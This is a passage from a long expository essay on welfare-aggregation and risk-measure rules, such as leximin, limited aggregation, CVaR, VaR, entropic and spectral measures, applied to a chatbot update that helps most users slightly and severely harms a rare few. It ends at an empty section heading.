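A condition about two people can settle a comparison among a million, as we can see by turning version B into version A step by step. We start with one victim at 1 and one user at 51, then lower the user to 50.5 and raise the victim by a hundred-millionth of a point. By Hammond equity, this is an improvement. We repeat the step with the same victim and each of the other users in turn. After 999,900 improvements, the whole majority is at 50.5 and the victim has gained about 0.01 points. Finally, we raise all hundred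 victims to 50.5, which is an improvement by the Pareto condition. This gives us version A, so A must be better than B. Even before the final step, anyone who accepts Hammond equity must let a gain of about 0.01 points to one person outweigh a total loss of almost half a million points.

d'Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without assuming Hammond equity, from limits on what we can know about other people. Suppose a developer can tell who is worse off than whom, but cannot compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses. It knows that the hundred are the worst off under version B, but "they lose more than the others gain" has no meaning for it, and neither do L and g. If the ranking must also ignore people whom the choice doesn't affect, the only rules left are leximin and its mirror image, which always sides with the best-off. Now suppose that the developer can compare gains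 but not levels. With independence, Pareto and anonymity, the only possible rule is the utilitarian sum.

This is a weak reason to adopt leximin, because we usually have some idea of both levels and gains. d'Aspremont and Gevers thought that a planner who compares people at all should be able to compare both, and asked which other rules would then be possible. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that if levels and gains are comparable but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, the remaining conditions allow only leximin and rules that agree with the utilitarian sum whenever the totals differ. Prioritarians avoid this result by treating the zero as meaningful, as the Atkinson rule does, or the unit, as the Kolm–Pollak rule does.

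### What Rawls wanted maximin for

John Rawls made maximin famous, but not as a rule for everyday decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, race, gender, talents or values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, these principles are for society's basic institutions, such as its constitution, property system and the legal form of the family. Rawls also measured people's positions by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, not by well-being.

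He thought it rational to choose by maximin under three conditions:

- The chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- The option with the best worst case is acceptable, so she cares relatively little about getting more.
- The other options have outcomes that she could not accept.

Rawls later gave the first condition only a minor role. He believed the choice of basic institutions meets all three, because it affects everything else in a person's life and nobody can renegotiate it afterwards.

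Harsanyi, who had defended the average with his impartial observer, thought maximin was a serious mistake. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job at home, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that she can take only if she flies there the next day. The worst that could happen if she flies is that she dies in a crash, so under maximin she should stay at home, however unlikely a crash may be. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. In Harsanyi's view, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain.

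Harsanyi's other examples involve several people. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with severe pneumonia. If treated, one would return to full health, while the other, who has terminal cancer, would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi expects common sense to favor the first patient, but thinks that Rawls must favor the second, who is less fortunate. This assumes that dying now would leave the cancer patient worse off than the other patient. If dying now would leave them equally badly off, the lowest level would be the same whoever got the drug. Under leximin, the doctor would then compare the survivors and treat the patient who can recover.

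Rawls replied in 1974 that Harsanyi was applying maximin to the wrong cases, since it "is a macro not a micro principle" and doesn't tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi answered that his examples work equally well with several hundred thousand patients competing for a country's medical resources, and asked how many people it is supposed to take for moral principles to change. His answer is good if "macro" just means "large", but Rawls's argument depends less on size than on the choice being unavoidable and irreversible. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls also distinguishes maximin as a standard of fairness between people from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. The flight to Chicago is an objection only to the rule for uncertainty, which even Rawls did not recommend in general.

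Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were modeling different moral ideals, and that neither made a technical error in decision theory. Harsanyi gives his observer an equal chance of being anyone because he wants an impersonal judgement, while Rawls leaves probabilities out to represent autonomy and reciprocity between citizens.

Rawls's conditions and subject matter don't fit a chatbot update very well. The developer can often estimate p, at least roughly, and can withdraw an update within days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A chatbot version is also not a basic institution. But the two conditions Rawls considered most important do hold, because version A is acceptable to everybody and being at 1 may not be acceptable to anyone. The hundred may also be unable to reverse what happened to them, even if the developer can reverse the update. An opponent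 of version B can borrow these reasons from Rawls, but would need to argue separately that they apply to a product.

### The price of absolute priority

Suppose version B harmed one person instead of a hundred. She ends at 50.49, a hundredth of a point below her level under version A, while the other 999,999 users end at 90.5, which is 40 points above theirs. Maximin and leximin still rank A above B, even though choosing A gives up almost 40 million points to spare one person a loss she would probably never notice. If the levels came from a survey, a hundredth of a point would be far smaller than the measurement error, so a single careless answer could change which version ranks higher.

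The rules also give little weight to how many people an update harms. Under maximin, leaving one user at 1 is as bad as leaving half a million users at 1. Leximin ranks the version with one victim higher, but only because it uses the number of people to break ties. If that victim were at 0.99, both rules would rank the version with half a million users at 1 above the version with one user at 0.99.

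Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation, for instance in studies of income tax, because it requires little information about people's utilities. A developer could likewise use it as a prompt to review the worst cases. If it were the only rule for choosing versions, it would block almost every update, because among a million users somebody would nearly always end up slightly worse off than the worst-off person would have been without the update.

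### Which harms may we add together?

Some philosophers have a different objection to the average, which is that it adds up things that nobody should add up. Thomas Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If we wait until the match ends, his injury will not get worse, but he will suffer for another hour. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching. With a plain sum, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. The philosopher James Hart points out that this would be true even if each viewer's loss were no worse than a passing itch.

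One response is to stop counting people altogether. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek considers a choice between saving one stranger and saving five others, and would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines a more surprising conclusion of Taurek's, about a choice between one stranger's life and another's arm. Taurek argues that the second stranger may save his own arm rather than the first stranger's life, and that what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, so we have no duty to save the life either. Parfit asks whether our position might give us a duty that the stranger lacks, since the arm obviously isn't ours. A person may be entitled to favor himself even if outsiders have no reason to favor him.

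Most people want to count the five strangers and still rescue Jones. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes a principle that allows both, "Aggregate Relevant Claims", which is a form of limited aggregation. As *On Limited Aggregation* lays out the principle, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help, and a claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We should then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims.

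In the running example, each of the hundred has a claim to version A worth 49.5 points, and each of the majority has a claim to version B worth half a point, about 1% as much. If 1% is too little to be relevant, A wins, no matter how many people would gain the half point. In the altered example, where one person loses 0.01 points and everyone else gains 40, the single person's claim is too weak to be relevant, so B wins. Limited aggregation therefore gives the intuitive answer in both cases, which neither the average nor maximin does.

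It also makes the choice depend heavily on where the cutoff lies. Suppose, setting aside the extra weight for being badly off, that claims count if they are at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. If the majority gained 4.9 points each from version B, their claims would be irrelevant and A would win. If they gained 5 points each, their claims would add up to about a thousand times those of the hundred, and B would win. Voorhoeve's rationale is that a person facing a small loss is not always permitted to put it ahead of a stranger's large one. For example, it would be wrong to save your own finger instead of a stranger's life, but perhaps not to save yourself from paralysis instead. This explains why there might be a cutoff, but it hardly gives developers a number to use in a formula.

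### Regrouping the claims

In 2018, the philosopher Joe Horton found a deeper problem, which Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* illustrates with two hospital wards. Suppose the harms, from least to most severe, are losing a finger, losing a limb, paraplegia and death. Two people facing one harm balance one person facing the next worse harm, and claims are relevant to harms up to two places worse. Lost limbs are then relevant to a death, but lost fingers are not. Ward A has one dying patient and Ward B has a thousand people about to lose a finger, so we send help to Ward A. Then a hundred people about to lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. On some versions of limited aggregation, the five limbs now outweigh the death and the thousand fingers outweigh the hundred limbs, so we should switch to Ward B. The new arrivals make Ward A lose its priority, even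 though it received twenty times as many of them as Ward B.

Hart agrees that this is absurd and concludes that we should reject those versions. But no version of limited aggregation can avoid a related problem when we combine separate choices. Five limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. If we pair the same four groups differently, the groups that lost now win: the death outweighs the thousand fingers, which are irrelevant to it, and the hundred cases of paraplegia outweigh the five limbs. If we must choose between the death and paraplegia cases together and the limb and finger cases together, either choice conflicts with one of these pairs of verdicts.

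Hart defends the result by arguing that claims interact. A football team with the better player in every position can still lose to one whose players work well together. Similarly, a claim about a finger may matter when paraplegia is at stake but not when a life is. This makes the result less mysterious, but a developer might still approve two updates one at a time and reject them as a package, even though the package has the same effects on the same people.

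Horton also argues that limited aggregation leads to unacceptable choices when decisions involve risk or are made in sequence. *Aggregation and Reductio* (Wu 2021) shows that the same difficulty arises without any risk, and traces it to principles about how a series of choices should fit together. Wu rejects those principles and keeps limited aggregation. A developer who releases dozens of updates would have to decide whether to judge each update separately or the series as a whole.

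### One death, five million headaches

Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, denies that any harm is too small to add. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most people are already committed to this by three comparisons that seem reasonable separately:

- One premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches lasting a day.
- It is worse for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying than for one person to die.
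- It is worse for five million people to have such headaches than for each of them to run that risk.

The last two comparisons imply that five million headaches are worse than one death, because the headaches are worse than five million small risks, which are worse than one death. This contradicts the first comparison. Norcross gives up the first comparison and accepts that enough headaches can outweigh a life.

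The case for the risks being worse than the death is that, on average, five of the five million people would die. The case for the headaches being worse than the risks is that people with headaches drive to buy painkillers, even though driving carries a small risk of a fatal accident, and few of us think they should stay at home.

Beckers and colleagues reply that the examples behind these comparisons involve different kinds of risk. In one, people drive to a pharmacy, and in the other a poisonous gas threatens a city. Experience has taught people to treat the danger of driving as practically zero, while a strange new danger frightens them, so they give it more weight than its probability warrants. Beckers and colleagues represent this with a function w that replaces each probability before they multiply it by the harm:

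weighted expected harm = sum of w(probability) × harm

If w is close to zero for the drive and well above one in a million for the gas, people can consistently rank the headaches above the risk from the drive and the risk from the gas above the death.

This is a plausible account of how people reach their judgements, but it doesn't show that the judgements are right. The probabilities in the two examples are the same, and on average five people die in each. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a maker of driverless cars can let them drive at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal accident, or at 80% of the limit, with half that risk. Arriving quickly has a utility of 1, arriving slowly 0.9 and dying minus a million. The slower cars' expected utility is about 0.4 higher, but customers prefer the faster ones. Setting the weight of such small probabilities to zero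 reproduces the customers' preference, but it also removes the deaths from the calculation, which a rule for rare, severe harms needs to prevent.

Exaggerating small probabilities would help the hundred only if the exaggeration were large. Suppose users regard 51 as the normal level, so that version A harms nearly everyone by half a point. Version B then gives each user a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 49.5 points. B's weighted harm is greater than A's only if w gives a probability of one in 10,000 a weight of more than about one in a hundred.

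### A penalty for harm to particular groups

Beckers and colleagues also propose a rule that keeps the sum but makes concentrated harm more expensive. The developer first lists the groups that no policy should harm disproportionately. It adds up the harm to everyone and then adds a penalty, α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average in the whole population by a margin β. (This α is a number of points of harm, and has nothing to do with the share of worst cases in CVaR.)

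With the default still at 51, version A's total harm exceeds B's by 495,000 points. The hundred victims' average harm under B is 49.5 points and the population's is about 0.005, so if the victims are a listed group and β is, for example, 10, the penalty applies. Version A then wins if α is more than 495,000 points. The largest possible total for a million users on this scale is 100 million points. If α were larger than that, a version that triggers the penalty could never beat one that does not.

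The developer must list the groups in advance, but nobody knows before launch which hundred users will be harmed. The developer might list a broader group, such as 10,000 users with a history of psychosis, and all hundred victims might belong to it. Because 99% of that group would be unharmed, its average harm would be only about half a point, and a β of 10 would not trigger the penalty. If the victims share only a trait that nobody recorded, no listed group will stand out.

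Beckers and colleagues suggest that the list could include every small set of people, such as all sets of up to five. Each of the hundred would then count as a group, and the developer would not need to know who they are. This would in effect limit how much a policy could harm any one person without a penalty. Unlike maximin, this limit would allow the altered version B, in which one person loses a hundredth of a point and everyone else gains 40.

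But the penalty is the same whether a version harms one small group or thousands. Suppose one user out of the million also fell to 1 under version A. Both versions would then incur the penalty, so it would cancel out and the developer would again be comparing total harm. With the default at 51, version B would win again, even though it severely harms a hundred users and version A only one. Among a million users, someone is likely to fare very badly under any version, so the penalty would often cancel out. A penalty for each person whose harm exceeds the margin would avoid the problem, but the developer would then have to decide how many small harms count as much as one of these large ones.

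## Averaging over the worst cases: CVaR and related risk measures

A penalty for each severely harmed person requires a threshold for severe harm. Risk managers in finance usually choose a tail share, α, instead, such as the worst 5% of cases. They then report either the outcome at the edge of that tail, called the value at risk (VaR), or the average outcome inside it, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). Both measures work equally well when the cases are users rather than simulated trading days.

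### The edge of the tail and the average inside it

Suppose a bank simulates its losses over the next month 1,000 times and chooses a tail share of 5%. Under the definitions in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999), the VaR is the smallest amount that the loss does not exceed in 95% of the simulations, and the CVaR is the average of the 50 largest losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev list the usual confidence levels as 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, which correspond to tail shares of 10%, 5% and 1%.

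For the chatbot, we replace simulations with users and losses with well-being, so that higher scores are better. The VaR is then the highest level that at least a share 1 − α of the users reach, and the CVaR is the average well-being of the worst-off α. Version A scores 50.5 on both measures whatever α is, because all its users are at that level. Version B's scores depend on α:

| Tail share α | Users in the tail | VaR of B | CVaR of B | Choice by CVaR |
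|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 51 | 50.9 | B |
| 1% | 10,000 | 51 | 50.5 | tie |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 51 | 46 | A |
| 0.005% | 50 | 1 | 1 | A |

At 5%, the tail consists of the hundred victims at 1 and 49,900 other users at 51, and their average is 50.9. At 0.1%, the tail consists of the victims and only 900 other users, and the average falls to 46.

Version B's VaR is 51 at both 5% and 1%, the same as if nobody had been harmed. It stays at 51 until α drops below 0.01%, the share of users who are victims. The VaR at 1% would also be the same whether those hundred users were at 1 or at 50. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, lists among VaR's disadvantages that it gives no information about losses beyond the edge of the tail.

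CVaR does respond to the hundred at every tail share, but at none of the three usual ones does it rank version A higher.

### The limit of 1/α

If α is at least p, the tail contains everyone who is severely harmed, and members of the majority fill the rest of it. The average inside the tail is then

CVaR of B = [p × (51 − L) + (α − p) × 51] / α = 51 − pL/α

Version A's score is 51 − g, so A ranks higher only if

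pL/α > g

Under the plain average, A beat B only if pL exceeded g. When α is at least p, CVaR multiplies the rare harm, pL, by 1/α before comparing it with the majority's gain, g. When α is smaller than p, the tail contains only victims, so B's score is 51 − L and the multiplier is 1/p, which is less than 1/α.

In the running example, the harm has to count more than 100 times as much as it does in the average, so the tail share α must be below 1%. At 0.1%, CVaR ranks the two versions as the average would if the chatbot had only 1,000 users, including all hundred victims.

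This makes the choice of α an ethical one, though it looks technical. A developer who copies 5% from finance has decided that a rare harm may count at most 20 times as much as it does in the average. With any fixed α, a sufficiently rare harm will still barely affect the score. Suppose version B ruined one user in 10 million instead of one in 10,000. At α = 0.1% its score would be 50.995, the same as its plain average in the original example. The measure would favor version A only if α were below 0.001%.

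Anyone who knows p, L and g can also use the condition to easily work out the α at which the ranking changes, then pick a value just above or below it to get the answer they want. The developer can avoid suspicion of doing this by fixing α before testing the versions.

### Coherence, and how VaR fails it

Long before anyone applied these measures to chatbots, mathematicians asked which properties a measure of risk should have. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four and called a measure that satisfies them coherent. For losses, where a higher score means more risk, they are:

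- Monotonicity: if one portfolio never loses more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
- Translation equivariance: adding the same amount to the loss in every case adds that amount to the risk.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every loss by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two portfolios held together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks.

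CVaR satisfies all four. VaR satisfies the first three but can violate subadditivity. Suppose a bank holds two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise losing nothing. With a tail share of 5%, each loan has a VaR of zero, because it loses nothing in 96% of cases. But the bank avoids any loss in only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of cases, so the VaR of the pair is 100, which is more than the sum of the individual VaRs.

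The CVaR of each loan is 80, since losses of 100 fill four-fifths of the 5% tail. For the pair, the tail consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both loans fail, and 4.84% in which exactly one does:

(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

This is well below 80 + 80, because the loans rarely fail together.

A developer could run into the same problem with features instead of loans. Two features that each ruin 4% of users would each pass a test based on VaR at 5% but fail it together. With CVaR, the sum of the features' separate scores is an upper limit on the score for their combined harm, provided that each user's total harm is the sum of the harms from each feature.

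Under VaR, risk can also disappear when losses are assigned at random. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) rules this out with a new axiom. Two banks must take on one loss each and toss a coin to decide who gets which, and they may agree in advance on a payment that depends on the result. The axiom requires that the lowest risk each bank can reach this way equal the average of the two losses' separate risks. Suppose one loss is 100 with a probability of 8% and the other is always zero. At α = 5%, their VaRs are 100 and 0, which average 50. After the toss, each bank has only a 4% chance of losing 100, so its VaR is zero even without a payment. Under CVaR, neither bank can reduce its risk below 50.

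In the same way, an update that ruins 8% of the people who receive it would fail a VaR test at 5%, but would pass if the developer released it to a random half of all users.

The choice of measure hardly matters for some distributions. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that if losses are normally distributed and an investor wants the least risk for a required return, minimizing VaR, CVaR or variance gives the same portfolio, as long as the required return limits the choice. Version B's outcomes are far from normally distributed, since almost everyone is at one level and a few people are very far below it. Bank regulators have since moved from VaR to CVaR, which they call expected shortfall.

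### A formula for finding the tail

To compute CVaR from its definition, one has to find the edge of the tail first. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that makes this unnecessary. For losses,

CVaR = the minimum over t of [ t + (average excess over t) / α ]

The excess is the loss minus t, or zero if the loss is smaller than t. Blier-Wong and colleagues interpret t in such formulas as an amount the bank pays in advance, and the excess as what remains to be paid later. Here each unit of the excess costs 1/α. Raising t by one unit costs one unit now and reduces the expected later cost by 1/α times the share of cases whose loss is above t. This lowers the total cost as long as that share is larger than α, so the best t lies at the edge of the tail, and the minimization also gives the VaR.

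For version B at α = 1%, we measure losses from the majority's level of 51. At t = 0, the average excess is 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005, and the formula gives 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. At t = 10, it gives 10 + 0.004/0.01 = 10.4, which is higher. Negative values of t also give higher results, because every user then has an excess. The minimum is therefore 0.5, which gives the table's value of 51 − 0.5 = 50.5.

The formula also prevents an error that can come from describing CVaR as the average of the losses beyond the VaR, as many texts do. That description is correct for the smooth distributions that Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999, but it fails for version B. At α = 1% the VaR of version B's losses is zero, so only the losses of the hundred victims are averaged. The result is 50, as if everyone in the tail had been ruined, and it would still be 50 if there were one victim instead of a hundred. Rockafellar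 and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions with such jumps, which any finite list of users produces.

Its main practical advantage is that one can search for the best decision and the best t at the same time. If losses depend linearly on the decision and the possible outcomes form a finite list, the problem becomes a linear program, which computers solve quickly even when it is large. Developers can use the same approach to train a model against its worst outcomes. Scoring a finished model is easier still. The standard method sorts all the outcomes first. *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time* (Agrawal, Doko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that skips the sorting and is about ten times faster for long lists.

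### The worst reweighting, and a promise to every large group

Agrawal and colleagues also give a second definition of CVaR, which mathematicians call the dual form. In a plain average of a million users, each user has a weight of one in a million. Suppose an opponent can redistribute these weights but can't raise anyone's weight to more than 1/α times its original value. The CVaR is the lowest average the opponent can reach.

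At α = 0.1%, the opponent can give each user a weight of at most one in a thousand. It gives that maximum to each of the hundred victims, who score 1. That accounts for 10% of the total weight, and the other 90% must go to people who score 51. The weighted average is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 51 = 46, as before.

The dual form implies that the average well-being of any group making up a fraction α or more of the users cannot be lower than the CVaR. This is because the group's average is itself a reweighting, which splits all the weight equally among the members and gives everyone else none, and a group that large stays within the cap. At α = 1%, version B's CVaR of 50.5 is a lower limit on the average for every group of at least 10,000 users. That holds for groups defined by age, language, illness or any combination of traits, including ones that nobody has recorded. Unlike the penalty that Beckers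 and colleagues proposed for harm to particular groups, CVaR doesn't need a list of those groups in advance.

The guarantee still allows smaller groups to have much lower averages. In the earlier example, the 10,000 users with a history of psychosis include all hundred victims, yet their average score is 50.5. The developer could truthfully report that no group of this size or larger averages below 50.5, even though a hundred people in this one score 1.

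The same argument applies when the mix of chatbot users changes. If each type of user fares as it did in the test and no type becomes more than 100 times as common, the new average will not be below the CVaR at 1%. Victims could grow from one in 10,000 users to one in 100, and the average would still be 50.5. Agrawal and colleagues note that every coherent measure has a dual form of this kind, with some set of permitted reweightings. The set differs from measure to measure.

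The limit of 1/α is therefore a feature of CVaR and not of coherence. Another coherent measure, the entropic value at risk, caps how far the weights as a whole may move instead of how far each may rise. It permits any reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most log(1/α):

sum of new weight × log(new weight / old weight) ≤ log(1/α)

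With α = 5%, an opponent can now give the hundred victims about 40% of the total weight, nearly 4,000 times their original share. Version B's score falls to 31.1, compared with a CVaR of 50.9 at the same α. This protects the hundred by blocking the update, but one ruined user in a billion would also block it, by lowering the score to 42.7. A developer who finds maximin too strict may find this measure too strict as well.

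### What CVaR leaves out

CVaR takes an ordinary average within the tail, so the objection to averaging over everyone also applies there, on a smaller scale. Moving well-being from one person in the tail to a much worse-off person in the tail doesn't change the score. For example, suppose a version leaves 1,000 users at 46 and everyone else at 51. At α = 0.1% it scores 46, the same as version B, which leaves 100 of the worst-off 1,000 at 1 and the other 900 at 51.

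Using more than one tail share reduces the problem. If the score is the average of the CVaR at 0.1% and the CVaR at 0.01%, the version with 1,000 users at 46 still scores 46, while version B scores (46 + 1)/2 = 23.5.

Gains outside the tail don't affect CVaR. Suppose a new version leaves the worst-off 1,000 users at 50.49 and raises the other 999,000 to 90. Under CVaR at 0.1%, version A still ranks higher, because 50.5 is more than 50.49. The same objection applies to maximin, except that maximin's score depends on one person instead of 1,000.

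Here the remedy is to mix CVaR with the average:

score = (1 − κ) × average + κ × CVaR

where κ (kappa) is a number between 0 and 1. Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, use this mixture, among others, to score how a classifier treats different groups. A rare harm now counts 1 − κ + κ/α times as much as in the average. With α = 0.1%, the mixture chooses version A over version B if κ is above about 0.099. At κ = 0.1 it gives B 50.4955, just below A's 50.5, and it gives the version with most users at 90 a score of about 86. With α = 1%, however, no mixture chooses version A, since even pure CVaR only produces a tie. Adding the average always weakens the protection, so the developer needs a smaller tail share to compensate.

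A third difficulty, which mixing does not remove, is that people unaffected by the choice can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 of the million users are at 0 under both versions, for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. At α = 0.1% they fill the entire tail, so both versions have a CVaR of 0 and the ruin of the hundred no longer affects it. A mixture would then favor B, because only the average distinguishes the two versions. Real user populations are likely to include such people.

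The developer could apply CVaR to changes in well-being instead of levels. The 1,000 would then have a change of zero. Version A would score 0, and version B would score −4.9, because its tail would contain the hundred victims, who lost 49 points each, and 900 people with no change. This solves the problem by ignoring how well off people were to begin with. A prioritarian would reject this, because a loss of 49 points would count the same for someone who started at 100 as for someone who started at 50.

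### Risk measures as welfare functions

Reading CVaR over people instead of cases has a mathematical basis. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) points out that the population in welfare economics plays the same mathematical role as the set of possible states in decision theory. A probability becomes a share of the population, and risk aversion becomes inequality aversion. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, also find strong connections between the theory that grew out of Artzner and colleagues' axioms and the theory of preferences under risk.

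Most of the rules discussed so far therefore exist in both fields under different names:

| Measure of risk | Rule for people | Ranking unchanged if everyone gains the same amount | Ranking unchanged if the unit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Utilitarian average | yes | yes |
| VaR | Quantile welfare | yes | yes |
| CVaR | Average of the worst-off share | yes | yes |
| Spectral measures | Rank-weighted averages | yes | yes |
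| Largest loss | Maximin | yes | yes |
| Entropic measure | Kolm–Pollak rule | yes | no |
| Certainty equivalent with constant relative risk aversion | Atkinson rule | no | yes |

CVaR connects two of these rules, since it is the average when α is 100% and maximin when the tail is a single person.

A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of outcomes ranked from best to worst, with weights that never fall as the outcomes get worse. In welfare economics, John Weymark and Menahem Yaari proposed functions of this form, which weight each person by rank. The best known corresponds to the Gini index of inequality. *Classical inequality indices, welfare functions, and the dual decomposition* (2012) shows that two related indices, by Bonferroni and De Vergottini, also correspond to averages that give lower incomes more weight.

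The Gini index belongs to the S-Gini family, which *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) describes as the most popular of Yaari's type. The family's parameter ρ (rho) measures aversion to inequality, and the ordinary Gini index has ρ = 2. When ρ is a whole number, the score is the well-being of the worst-off person among ρ people drawn at random, averaged over all possible draws. With ρ = 2, about one draw in 5,000 includes a victim of version B, so B scores 50.990 and beats A comfortably. Version A wins only when ρ is at least 101. As with CVaR, a rare harm must count about 100 times as much as it does in the average for A to win, and the ordinary Gini index only doubles its weight.

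A result going back to the mathematician Shigeo Kusuoka, set out in *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), explains the similarity. It implies that every spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs with different tail shares, and that every such mixture is a spectral measure.

Choosing a weighted mixture of CVaRs means choosing "how to distribute attention across depths of tail", as *Distributional Deep Hedging* puts it. Mixing CVaR with the average is a simple case, since the average is the CVaR with a tail share of 100%. Finance has also borrowed ideas from the study of inequality. *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles* (2013) recounts how Shlomo Yitzhaki built a measure of risk from the Gini mean difference, the average income gap between two people chosen at random.

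Part of CVaR's appeal is that, unlike the Atkinson and Kolm–Pollak rules, it needs neither a meaningful zero nor a meaningful unit, as the last two columns of the table show. CVaR is still not among the rules that Deschamps and Gevers's result allows when neither is meaningful, because it violates two of their other conditions. It can ignore a gain that harms nobody, and its ranking can depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Mixing it with the average fixes only the first problem.

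Blier-Wong and colleagues find a similar conflict. One of their axioms requires that the ranking of two losses stay the same when a coin flip decides whether each is replaced by the same third loss. When the losses are spread across a population, this means that adding an equal number of unaffected people must not change the ranking. Within the family of measures they study, the entropic measure satisfies this axiom and CVaR satisfies positive homogeneity, but only the plain average satisfies both. A developer who wants to give extra weight to bad outcomes must therefore choose between a rule that depends on the unit of well-being and one that lets the number of unaffected people change the ranking.

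### Averages hidden inside the risk measure

Researchers often apply these measures to groups instead of individuals. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) start from a classifier's average loss in each group, such as men and women, and ask how to combine these averages into one score. Their axioms are those of coherence plus two more. The first, anonymity, requires the score to depend only on the distribution of losses. The second requires the score to be higher than the average whenever the groups' losses differ. CVaR meets all the axioms, and they identify its two extremes with Rawls's maximin and Harsanyi's impartial observer, applied to groups.

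The result depends on how the developer divides users into groups. Suppose half of version B's users are men and half are women, and the victims include fifty of each. Both groups then have an average of 50.995, so every coherent measure gives B that score, including CVaR at any α. The CVaR at 0.1% falls to 46 only if each person is a separate group, which Williamson and Menon's framework also allows.

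*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) uses coherent risk measures as a government's standard for deciding who should receive a treatment, such as a place at college. Using data on how close people grew up to a college, the paper finds that a risk-averse planner would admit a substantially different set of people from a planner who maximizes the average. The places shift towards people with lower welfare, although the planner sets no special weights or targets for any group. In data from a job training program, both planners would treat the same people.

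Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without college, so Burgh and Melo apply the risk measure to the average welfare expected for people with the same recorded characteristics. They prove that the best score calculated this way is an upper limit on the best score for individual outcomes. For a chatbot, this limit could be far too high. If the recorded characteristics don't distinguish the hundred victims from other users, everyone's expected well-being under version B is 50.995, and so is the planner's CVaR.

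Fadina and Schmidt (2024), in *When fairness metrics fail*, raise the different objection that a good score on a fairness risk measure doesn't guarantee a small gap between groups, because the score depends heavily on the groups' sizes. In version B, even if the developer treats the hundred as a group of their own, the CVaR at 5% is 50.9, while the gap between them and everyone else is 50 points. Dentcheva and Tian's other main measure adds an explicit penalty for groups whose losses are above average, but in its simplest form it weights each group's penalty by the group's size. For version B, this penalty adds at most 0.005 points to an average loss of 0.005.

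How much this matters depends on Parfit's distinction between equality and priority. Someone who cares about the gap itself needs a different measure, but someone who cares about how badly off people are can accept a large gap if those at the bottom are doing well enough. CVaR sets a floor for them as long as the group's share is at least α.

What the developer adds up before applying the measure also matters. In *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026), a planner combines the payoffs of different groups into weighted sums and then evaluates the risk of those sums with entropic measures. This protects against states of the world in which the total is low, but not against low well-being for particular people. If version B is certain to ruin exactly a hundred users, its total involves no risk. If the weights are equal on average for every user, the planner still chooses version B, however risk-averse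 the planner is.

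## Harm spread across people and harm spread by chance

That planner combines outcomes across people first and then across chance events, and reversing the order can change the result. A chatbot developer has to do both, because an update reaches many people and nobody knows its exact effects in advance.

We can set the problem out as a table with a row for each person and a column for each state of the world, meaning one complete way that things could turn out. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, compare three small tables of this kind, building on an example by the economist Peter Diamond. Here they are with two users, a coin toss and the well-being levels of version B:

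| | Bob is the victim: heads | Bob is the victim: tails | Coin picks the victim: heads | Coin picks the victim: tails | Shared fate: heads | Shared fate: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 51 | 51 | 51 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 51 | 1 |

Each row shows one person's prospects, and each column shows how both people fare under one result of the coin toss. Every arrangement contains two 51s and two 1s, so the average is always 26. Anyone who prefers one arrangement to another must therefore care about where the 1s are.

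### A hundred expected victims in three patterns

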